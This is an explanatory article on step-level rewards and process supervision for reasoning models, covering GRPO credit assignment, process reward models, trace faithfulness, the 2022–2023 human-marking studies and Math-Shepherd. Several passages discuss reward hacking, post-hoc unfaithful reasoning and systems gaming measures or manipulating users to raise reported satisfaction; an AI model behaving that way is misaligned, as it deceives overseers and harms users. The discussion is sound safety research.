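# Process supervision and planning in reasoning models trained with step-level rewards

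## Step-level rewards, planning and what it means to trust a reasoning step

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded text more likely. The simplest reward, called an *outcome reward*, depends only on the final result. *Process supervision* also judges the working, usually by giving each step a *step-level reward* (or process reward).

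Judging each step of a long solution is useful because a single verdict at the end gives little information about which steps were right or wrong. It also matters for trust, because people read a model's reasoning to check a proof or to see why the model recommended something, and bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer. In the early studies, in 2022 and 2023, people marked mathematics solutions line by line. Later methods get their marks from many other sources, and the marks do not always mean the same thing.

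### Writing a trace, and training on it

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the question and everything written so far, and the software draws one. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the full text into the question, the *reasoning trace* and the answer. A simple rule, such as starting a new step at every sentence or blank line, is often enough to split the trace into steps. The size of a step then depends on layout habits the model picked up in training, so one step in one model's trace may be three in another's.

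In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain why writing out steps helps a model reason. Each token takes one pass through the network, and a pass has a fixed depth, so a single pass cannot handle every instance of a problem that needs more stages as it gets harder. Written steps get around this limit because each new pass can read the results of earlier ones. Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a search. From a state $s_{t-1}$, the model applies an operation $f_t$, chosen based on that state, to reach $s_t$, and it stops at the first state that passes a stopping test. Both the next operation and the number of steps depend on what the search has found so far. This argument does not guarantee that the trace is a full record of the computation, because a pass can also compute things that the model never writes down.

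In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next piece of text, and one complete attempt at a problem is a *rollout*. A checking program or a trained reward model supplies the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, compares a reward model to the environment in older reinforcement learning, except that trainers can shape the reward model. That freedom brings a risk of *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the reward without doing what the trainers wanted to measure. Lambert notes in the accompanying lectures that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned mainly from rewards that a program can verify.

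The update itself is short to state:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $J$ is the expected reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. In Lambert's paraphrase, training finds the direction to change the weights that makes each token more likely, then scales the change by how good the token was. The scaling factor, $\Psi_t$, makes the token more likely in that context if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

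Choosing $\Psi_t$ well is the problem of *credit assignment*, or working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, gives typical trace lengths of about 500 tokens for easy school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Outcome training provides only one right-or-wrong reward for all of those tokens.

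### The GRPO advantage

The usual choice for $\Psi_t$ is the *advantage*, meaning how much better an attempt or step did than the average expected at that point. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict that average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with the second network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same question and takes the group's own average as the baseline. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of token $t$ in attempt $i$ is

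$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The full GRPO objective also caps how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference model. Neither changes how credit is divided within an attempt.

Only the left side of the formula depends on $t$, so an outcome reward gives every token in an attempt the same credit, whether it belongs to the decisive idea, an arithmetic slip or the word "so". Zhang calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter traces. It can work because, over many groups, tokens that tend to appear in successful attempts receive more positive updates than negative ones, and the undeserved credit partly averages out. *VeriGate* (2026) also points out that if all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing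 from the group. This happens on problems that are far too hard or far too easy.

### Four attempts at one problem

A field measures 3 metres by 6 metres, and fencing costs 2 dollars a metre. The perimeter is 18 metres, so fencing the field costs 36 dollars. The area is also 18, in square metres, so a solution that mistakenly uses the area instead of the perimeter can still reach the right answer.

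| Attempt | Step 1: length of fence | Step 2: cost | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × (3 + 6) = 18 (right) | 18 × 2 = 36 (right) | 1 |
| B | 3 × 6 = 18 (wrong) | 18 × 2 = 36 (right) | 1 |
| C | 2 × (3 + 6) = 18 (right) | 18 × 2 = 38 (wrong) | 0 |
| D | 3 + 6 = 9 (wrong) | 9 × 2 = 18 (right) | 0 |

The outcome rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every token in A and B gets an advantage of +1 and every token in C and D gets −1. (Some implementations, such as the example in Hugging Face's online course, divide by one less than the number of attempts when computing the standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±0.87.) Training therefore encourages B's confusion of area with perimeter as strongly as A's correct first step. It also discourages C's first step, even though it is the same as A's.

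Step-level scoring instead gives 1 to a step that is right given what precedes it and 0 to one that is wrong. DeepSeekMath describes a version of GRPO that normalises all the step scores in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and every later step. Here, five of the eight steps score 1, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A right step's score normalises to +0.77 and a wrong one's to −1.29.

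| Attempt | Outcome reward: all tokens | Step rewards: tokens of step 1 | Step rewards: tokens of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1.55 | +0.77 |
| B | +1 | −0.52 | +0.77 |
| C | −1 | −0.52 | −1.29 |
| D | −1 | −0.52 | +0.77 |

B's wrong first step now gets a negative advantage, −0.52. But C's correct first step gets the same value, because its sum includes C's later mistake. D's second step gets a positive advantage even though D's final answer is wrong, since 9 × 2 really is 18. Some researchers would not score that step at all. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) discard every step after the first wrong one from their training data. Credit assignment therefore depends on the rule that turns marks into advantages as well as on the marks themselves.

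### Process reward models

People cannot mark every rollout of a training run by hand, so a trained model called a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a trace. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number at the end of each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as $r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$, where $x$ is the question, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps through step $t$, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Steps after $t$ do not affect the score.

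Training needs example traces with a label $y_i$ for each of their $K$ steps, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The standard loss, which Lambert gives, is the cross-entropy summed over the steps and averaged over the traces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \big)\right]$$

For a good step, only the first term is nonzero. A score of 0.9 then gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Many PRMs use three labels, with a neutral one between correct and incorrect. An *outcome reward model* can train on almost the same loss, except that every token gets the label of the final answer, so all of attempt B would be labeled good.

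Developers can use a PRM's scores as rewards during training. After training, they can use the scores to rank finished attempts or to guide a search by dropping weak partial solutions early.

### Two meanings of a good step

The loss does not specify what $y_i = 1$ means. It may mean that the step is correct, or that the step makes a correct final answer likely. In the second case, the target is the probability of success from that point on, known in reinforcement learning as the *value* of the state. Zhang and colleagues stress the difference between a PRM in the strict sense, which evaluates the step itself, and a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. That prediction also depends on which model finishes the solution, since a strong model may recover from an error that would cause a weak one to fail.

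Attempt B shows how the two meanings differ. Its first step is wrong, but its value is close to 1 because anyone who continues from "18 metres of fence" and multiplies correctly will get 36. For the opposite case, Lee and Hockenmaier discuss the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 5, 7, 6 and 4, the opening step 5 + 7 = 12 can lead to a solution (12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24). The opening step 7 − 5 = 2 is also correct arithmetic, but it can't lead to a solution because no combination of 2, 6 and 4 makes 24.

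Value is attractive in practice because estimating it requires only the known answer to the problem, not a judge of the reasoning. It may also be the better target if the aim is a policy that gets more answers right, since a true step doesn't help if it doesn't lead to the answer. But a reader who wants to rely on the step itself needs to know whether it is true, and a high value doesn't guarantee that.

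How to combine step scores into one score for a whole solution depends on how we resolve the same ambiguity. Suppose a PRM that judges correctness gives solution A's steps 0.9 and 0.9, and solution B's steps 0.1 and 0.9.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A sum grows with length, so ten doubtful steps at 0.5 would beat attempt A. Zhang's survey describes PURE, a method that replaces the sum of future step rewards with their minimum because a policy can raise a sum by adding safe steps. A product treats the scores as independent probabilities that each step is right and gives the probability that all of them are. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that with scores of 0 or 1, a single wrong step invalidates the whole solution. But products shrink as steps are added, and ten steps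 at 0.9 come to only 0.35. The minimum is the score of the weakest step, however many others there are.

Using only the last score makes sense when the scores estimate value, even though it cannot distinguish A from B in this table. Zhang and colleagues argue that such estimates depend on one another, so multiplying them is a mistake, and that the last one already draws on the entire solution. However, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) acknowledges that using only the last score makes the PRM work much like an outcome model.

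### Three senses of planning

Step-level rewards often come up together with planning, a word that researchers use for at least three different activities.

One is *tree search*, in which a program outside the model keeps several partial solutions, draws a few continuations of each, scores them, and continues from the promising ones. When the branches are pieces of written reasoning, this is often called "tree of thought". *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) works in this setting. On the fence problem, a search could keep both "add up the sides" and "multiply the sides" and use a step score to choose between them.

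Planning can also mean choosing an approach in words within a single trace, such as "first find the perimeter" or "this is getting messy, try induction". The words that choose or change the approach, rather than carry it out, are *planning tokens*. The plan is part of the trace's text, and no outside program creates branches. Zhang describes a method, SPO, that cuts traces at such turning points, for instance between setting up an equation and solving it. Correctness is a poor standard for planning phrases. "Try induction", for example, is neither true nor false, so a judge can only assess whether it was sensible to try.

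The oldest sense of planning, from classical planning, is finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The field goes back to a 1970s system named STRIPS. A planning problem consists of a set of states, a starting state $s_0$, a set of goal states $S_G$, a rule for which actions are admissible in each state, and a function $f$ that gives the next state. A plan is a list of actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ in which each $a_i$ is admissible in state $s_{i-1}$ and leads to $s_i = f(a_i, s_{i-1})$, and the final state $s_m$ is in $S_G$. *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) applies essentially the same definition to language models, with the model producing the list.

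Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and the goal is to have blue on red. One plan is to move red to the table, then blue onto red. Starting by moving blue is not allowed, because red is on top of it. A program can check whether each action is legal without judging prose, which makes such puzzles attractive for step-level training. But a "good" step can still mean either one that is legal or one that makes progress. Lifting the red block and putting it back where it was, for example, is legal but brings the goal no closer.

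### Correct, consistent, faithful

Calling a reasoning step trustworthy can mean that it is correct, that it agrees with the answer, or that it reflects how the model reached that answer.

A step is *correct* if it is true or follows validly from what precedes it, as in "18 × 2 = 36". Nwadike and colleagues call a whole trace "valid" if each step is correct and the steps fit the conclusion. It helps to treat that fit separately, because the steps can all be correct and still not fit the conclusion.

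A step is *consistent* if it agrees with the answer given. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, gives an example of inconsistency in which the trace ends with "the answer should be B" but the model submits C. Only the final judgement in the trace counts, so a model may change course without being inconsistent. Attempt D is consistent from start to finish but its answer is wrong, so consistency does not show that a step is true.

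A step is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose someone adds "my brother says it's 36" to the fence problem. If the model settles on 36 because of that remark and then writes out attempt A, the trace is correct and consistent but unfaithful. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, call this post-hoc reasoning, meaning steps built afterwards to justify an answer already fixed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes similar real cases from earlier work, in which a suggested answer in the prompt changed a model's answer but the stated reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Faithful reasoning can also be wrong, as it would be if the model behind attempt B really did multiply the sides to get the length of the fence.

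Lee and Hockenmaier warn that "faithful" more commonly means that a text agrees logically with the question and the earlier steps. Faithfulness in the sense that concerns what produced the answer is by far the hardest of the three properties to establish because, as Shen and colleagues stress, nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly. Reading the trace more closely does not help. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) formalizes this with a toy case that has a problem $e_1$, one written step $e_2$ and an answer. A stepwise reasoner computes the answer from $e_2$ regardless of the problem, while a skip-step reasoner computes it from $e_1$ regardless of the step. Both give the same answer on a correct, unaltered trace.

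To separate them, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by changing "18 metres" to "20 metres" in attempt A and letting the model finish. An answer of 40 suggests that the model used the written step, while 36 suggests that the result came from elsewhere. The test is not conclusive, because a capable model might correct the altered figure without showing the correction.

A PRM scores steps using only the question and the text of the steps, without access to the computation that produced them. If one model relied on its steps to reach an answer and another wrote the same steps without using them, both would receive the same step rewards. These rewards can push a policy towards correct steps, and towards steps consistent with the answer if the scoring also covers the answer, but they can improve faithfulness only indirectly.

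## Steps marked by people: the 2022 and 2023 mathematics studies

The most direct way to supervise reasoning is to have a person read a solution and mark each line. DeepMind tried this on school arithmetic in 2022, and OpenAI on competition mathematics in 2023. These two studies were the first to compare in detail how marking the steps affects the answers and the steps themselves, and much of the later work on step-level rewards builds on them. Their models are now several generations old, and current systems find the problems easy.

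### Right answers and sound traces

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used a 70-billion-parameter language model. Their problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, with about 7,100 for training and 1,319 for testing.

At one extreme, the only human reasoning the model saw was five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program discarded those with a wrong final answer, and the team trained the model to imitate the rest. The team ran five rounds of this and kept the best resulting model. This method is expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that imitates selected attempts instead of weighting tokens by an advantage. At the other extreme, the model learned to imitate the step-by-step solutions that people had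 written for GSM8K.

Other versions added a reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. A process reward model (PRM) learned from human marks to predict whether all the steps so far were correct. Either reward model could guide the training. With the ORM, the model being trained imitated the highest-scoring of 96 full solutions. With the PRM, the model being trained wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and the procedure kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there.

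At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the team picked one by majority vote over the final answers or by a reward model's scores. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems where the chosen solution had a wrong answer. *Trace error* is the share of solutions with a correct answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. Attempt B at the fence problem, which confuses area with perimeter, would count as a trace error but not as a final-answer error.

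| Training | Picked by | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%), with range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitate human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitate own right-answer solutions | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitate human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitate human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
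| Expert iteration on ORM scores, no human solutions | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Under majority vote, the model trained only on final answers got nearly as many problems right as the model trained on human solutions. Its training used one to four tokens of human-supplied text per problem, while a written solution takes hundreds. But it used faulty steps to reach 19.8% of its correct answers, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions.

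The reason is that a filter on final answers removes only solutions with wrong answers. Most mistakes in a word problem change the answer, so the filter catches them, and the surviving solutions are mostly good examples to imitate. Solutions like attempt B also survive, and because imitating them doesn't raise final-answer error, nothing in training discourages them. Uesato and colleagues print one such case, about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly works out six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get 12, the right answer for two days.

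The ORM results are harder to explain because this reward model learned only from final answers. Using it to pick solutions still cut the trace error of the model trained on human solutions from 11.4% to 4.4%. Uesato and colleagues found that its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step marks 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suggest that a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare it with the one given, so an ORM trained on such problems becomes a rough PRM. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. In other settings bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report.

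The study does not show that low trace error requires people to mark steps. The lowest trace error in the table, 3.4%, comes from expert iteration on ORM scores, although that model had first imitated human solutions. Without any human solutions beyond the five in the prompt, the ORM still brought trace error down to 5.5%. The poor results came from training directly on the final answer.

### How far the annotators agreed

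The ranges in the table are wide because annotators disagreed. The low end counts a solution as faulty only if both raters said so, and the high end counts it if either did. The ranges overlap, but the ordering of the main comparisons is the same at both ends. For example, when an ORM selects the solutions, the share that is faulty is 2.1% after training on right answers and 0.6% after training on human solutions at the low end, and 22.8% and 8.3% at the high end. The low-end shares amount to only about four solutions and one solution, because annotators checked 200 right-answer solutions per model.

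Finding competent markers was difficult even for school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues asked candidates to find the first major mistake in each of four solutions and required at least three correct answers. Only 21 of 91 passed. The team later dropped four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with the others, which removed about a fifth of the training data and left 1,560 marked solutions. They also tried asking markers to rewrite the mistaken step, but found it hard to explain precisely what makes a good correction.

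For the training data, which came from problems the model tended to get wrong, the remaining raters agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. On the right-answer solutions used to measure trace error, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the trace was sound, which looks similar but is much worse. The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. Most right-answer solutions are sound, so two raters who pass nearly everything will agree about 80% of the time without looking closely. That leaves a kappa of 0.34, compared with 0.915 on the training data. When the final answer is wrong there is usually one clear slip to find. When it is right, a flaw can be subtle. Human marks were therefore least reliable on right answers with bad reasoning, the one kind of failure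 that checking the answer cannot catch. Of five randomly chosen traces that annotators had marked as faulty, Uesato and colleagues themselves thought one was fine: the annotator had objected to a blank line.

### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more steps marked by people. They built their large models from GPT-4 and used MATH, a dataset of competition-style problems. Their own dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems.

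Labelers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A *neutral* step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A *positive* step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is *negative*, including steps that are unreasonable but not false. The scheme mixes the two meanings of a good step, correctness and usefulness, but keeps enough detail to separate them later. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good when scoring solutions, so their PRM mostly measures correctness. Counting neutral steps as bad instead changed the main result by less than one percentage point.

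The dataset's public page, *PRM800K*, shows one labeled example, in which a model tries to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model first restates the goal, and the labeler marks this step neutral because it is correct but makes no progress. The model then proposes factoring both numbers, which the labeler also marks neutral. Next it writes that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, and the labeler marks this step negative because the product is 320,000.

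In the main phase of the project, labelers stopped at the first error in each solution. Lightman and colleagues did this partly to make the comparison with outcome supervision fair. For a correct solution, outcome and process labels both show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the process label also shows where it is. Marking the later steps as well would have given process supervision a further advantage.

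### Picking one solution out of 1,860

Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward models on the marks. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the generator, the model that wrote the solutions. It stayed fixed after a short round of imitation that taught it to write one step per line. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes training a model by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which is easy to misread because no model in the study received such rewards for its own reasoning.

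The study tested how well reward models select solutions. The generator produced up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, a reward model ranked them, and a program checked the final answer of the top one. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of its step scores. The results are in the conference version of the paper (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024).

| Method of choosing | Problems solved (%) |
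|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6 |
| ORM | 72.4 |
| PRM | 78.2 |

The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also a wrong one that scores well. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM, but not the PRM, got slightly worse as the pool grew. The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen, solving 72.9% against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority vote.

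These figures do not isolate the effect of marking steps, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's consisted mainly of carefully chosen wrong answers. For a cleaner test, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using their large PRM in place of human labelers. One series of models learned from step labels, another from the large PRM's label for each whole solution, and a third from a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size.

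Whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM also gave better results than the final-answer check. Both methods attach a single label to a solution, but the answer check accepts attempt B, while the PRM may reject it. Process supervision therefore has two advantages over ordinary outcome supervision: it avoids rewarding solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and it identifies where bad solutions go wrong. Step labels still gave better results than the PRM's whole-solution verdicts, which share the first advantage, so locating the error helps by itself.

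The result seems to conflict with the near-tie on final answers in the DeepMind study. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. Their curves show a little process supervision performing about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, with process supervision pulling ahead as the number of labeled solutions grows. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as PRM800K contains.

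However, best-of-many selection is an indirect test of whether a PRM can check steps. In a later study at Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. At finding the first wrong step in a solution, this PRM averaged 56.5 on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The same model scored 40.1 when trained on over three times as many examples labeled by an automatic method, which completes each partial solution many times and measures how often the final answer is right. But when used to pick the best of eight solutions, the PRM trained on human labels picked one with a right answer 64.9% of the time, below both the automatic method's 65.9% and the 66.2% of a plain majority vote.

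The two rankings can disagree because selection counts only the final answer. A PRM that rejects a right answer with bad working gets no credit, and loses a point if its next choice is wrong. So the 78.2% shows that human marks made a reward model better at finding right answers in a large pool, but it does not measure how often the chosen solutions had sound steps, which Lightman and colleagues did not report.

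### The cost of a mark, and choosing what to mark

The labeler in the published example took 278 seconds to give seven marks (the third step came with four alternative versions). If that were typical, 75,000 solutions would take about 5,800 hours. One example can't establish an average, but it shows why OpenAI wanted to avoid using labelers' time on solutions that would do little to improve the PRM.

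Lightman and colleagues used *active learning* to choose which solutions to show people. They looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scores highly even though the final answer is wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so a human mark is sure to correct something. They collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds.

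"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates that choosing mostly convincing wrong answers for labeling makes each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The estimate comes from small-scale experiments in which the large PRM supplied the labels, because repeating the human data collection without active learning would have cost too much. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Four-fifths of the training set came from its most convincing wrong answers, and the rest from the most convincing solutions that remained. The estimate is a ratio of slopes between fitted lines, and the largest training set fell slightly below its line. Retraining the small model along the way, as the team had done when collecting human labels, was unstable and brought no improvement.

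Selection also skewed the dataset toward wrong answers. In the main phase, only 13.2% of the solutions ended in a correct answer, although 74.1% of the marked steps were correct, because most wrong solutions begin with correct steps. PRM800K must therefore contain relatively few solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, the kind DeepMind's annotators had disagreed about.

OpenAI screened its labelers too. Each had to mark 30 test solutions and agree with the researchers' marks on at least 75% of them, and the team mixed further test items into the work to catch labelers whose accuracy slipped. The team gave labelers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. In an earlier phase, labelers could write their own step when all the model's suggestions were bad. This often led to long runs of sensible remarks that hardly advanced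 the solution, and the team dropped the option.

Despite this care, the resulting PRM missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution counts 30 equally likely outcomes, treats only five as successful, one for each colour, and gives 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she moved and can return either one, so ten outcomes are successful and the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted the miscount, which looks plausible unless the reader redoes the count.

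### Training on the scores

Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning against the PRM a natural next step. Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) tried this on a small scale in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*. They trained OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using PPO and two reward models trained on PRM800K. One scored each step. The other judged whether a whole solution contained any wrong step, so even this "outcome" model learned from human step marks rather than final answers.

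Pan and colleagues combined the step scores into one number, using the average, product, maximum or minimum, and gave the policy this number as a reward at the last token, so the policy did not receive step-level rewards here either. The other tokens received only a penalty for drifting from the original model. This left the same credit-assignment problem as in outcome training.

Taking the maximum of the step scores gave the best result on GSM8K, raising accuracy by 33% relative to the starting model, while taking the average or minimum lowered it. Every way of combining the step scores lowered accuracy on the harder MATH problems. The whole-solution reward raised MATH accuracy by about 18% in relative terms but lowered GSM8K accuracy.

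The maximum did best, which is odd because it rewards a solution only for its best step, on the theory that one decisive idea may be enough. Attempt B would therefore score as well as attempt A. The minimum, which is closest to checking every line, failed. The gain on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that judging steps improved the reasoning. Pan and colleagues measured only final answers, so it is unknown whether the steps were sound.

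The loss on MATH is also surprising because the reward models were trained on solutions to MATH problems. Pan and colleagues suspect that their PRM, at 300 million parameters, was too small to judge complex mathematics. The policy was also weak. In side experiments that used only one of the two problem sets for reinforcement learning, it solved between 0.5% and 2.6% of the test problems. With models this small, the results don't establish whether PRM training works in general. They show that human marks that are good for ranking solutions are not necessarily good for training, and that the rule for combining scores can determine the outcome.

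### The claim that process supervision is safer

OpenAI presented its results as progress in safety as well as accuracy. The research organisation Ought had made the safety argument a year earlier in *The spectrum* (2022), where it called supervising process "safety by construction". Ought argued that a capable system optimised for a measured outcome will eventually game the measure if corrupting a sensor or an institution is easier than doing the job. It proposed building systems from parts whose roles people understand, and judging each part by whether it does the right thing. Engineers similarly trusted the James Webb telescope to unfold in space because they understood the plan and the modules, not because they had watched earlier copies succeed.

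Uesato and colleagues applied the argument to training. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction over many conversations could raise that total by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, an action earns no extra reward for later changes it causes in users' preferences, so training does not encourage the nudging.

Lightman and colleagues, and OpenAI in its announcement, also argued that process supervision is more likely to produce reasoning that people can follow, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They noted that safer methods often reduce performance, and that this loss, called an *alignment tax*, discourages developers from adopting them. OpenAI reported a negative alignment tax because the model trained with process supervision, the method it considered safer, also solved more problems.

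OpenAI found the negative alignment tax by comparing reward models that chose from the same pool of finished solutions. This does not show that a policy trained on step rewards would be more capable, and in the small test by Pan and colleagues, such a policy got worse at MATH. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

DeepMind's trace-error results are the best evidence for the claim about endorsed reasoning, since OpenAI's main test counted only final answers. Supervising the steps produced sounder steps, but so did an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on final answers. Later studies that use programs to check each step measure trace quality more directly.

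Neither study tested the claim about gaming. A model solving word problems has no users to manipulate and no sensors to corrupt, so the claim rests on argument. The argument requires that a step earn no reward through its effect on later steps, a condition that is easy to break in practice. DeepMind's PRM training met it by treating every step as a separate episode. The step-level version of GRPO in the DeepSeekMath paper does not, because it credits each step with the scores of all the steps after it. *MONA* (2025), which develops the idea further, makes the condition explicit. It trains the agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later, and never on what actually happens later. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Hacking within a single step remains possible, but should be easier to deal with.

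A different objection is that the written steps may not be the process that matters. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the term conflates a plan to have people score what the model writes with a hope that nothing else important happens inside the model. The essay accepts that judging steps without letting their real-world consequences feed back into training removes one incentive to seek power. But it predicts that the scoring will encourage explanations that persuade the people who check them, which could become manipulative or false where those people can't verify the claims. It also predicts that the alignment tax will become very high for more capable systems, even if it was zero or negative for the models of the time.

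Uesato and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a trace does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. Human marks can show that a step is correct, but neither study tested whether any step reflected that reasoning. OpenAI's later policy is to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, because it uses the traces to detect misbehaviour and expects that enough training pressure on them would make them less informative.

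## Steps labelled by completing the solution many times: Math-Shepherd

A computer can label the steps of a solution without human marks if it has the correct final answer. It cuts the solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many completions reach that answer. The best-known version is *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which Wang, Li and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2024.

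### From final answers to step labels

Take a problem with a known answer $a^*$ and a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_K$. To label step $s_k$, a model called the *completer* receives the problem and the steps up to and including $s_k$, and writes $N$ endings. A program reads off their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. Math-Shepherd has two ways of turning these answers into a label. The *soft* label is the share that are right:

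$$y_k^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The *hard* label asks only whether any ending succeeded:

$$y_k^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues had LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, complete the solution eight times from each step. They then trained a PRM on the labels so that scoring a new solution would need no completions.

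The four attempts at the fence problem show what such labels look like. Suppose a completer solves the problem from scratch in six of eight tries, and does as follows when it starts from the partial solutions:

| Solution so far | Right endings (of 8) | Soft label | Hard label | Is the last step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C: 2 × (3 + 6) = 18 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| B: 3 × 6 = 18 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | No |
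| D: 3 + 6 = 9 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| C, continued: 18 × 2 = 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
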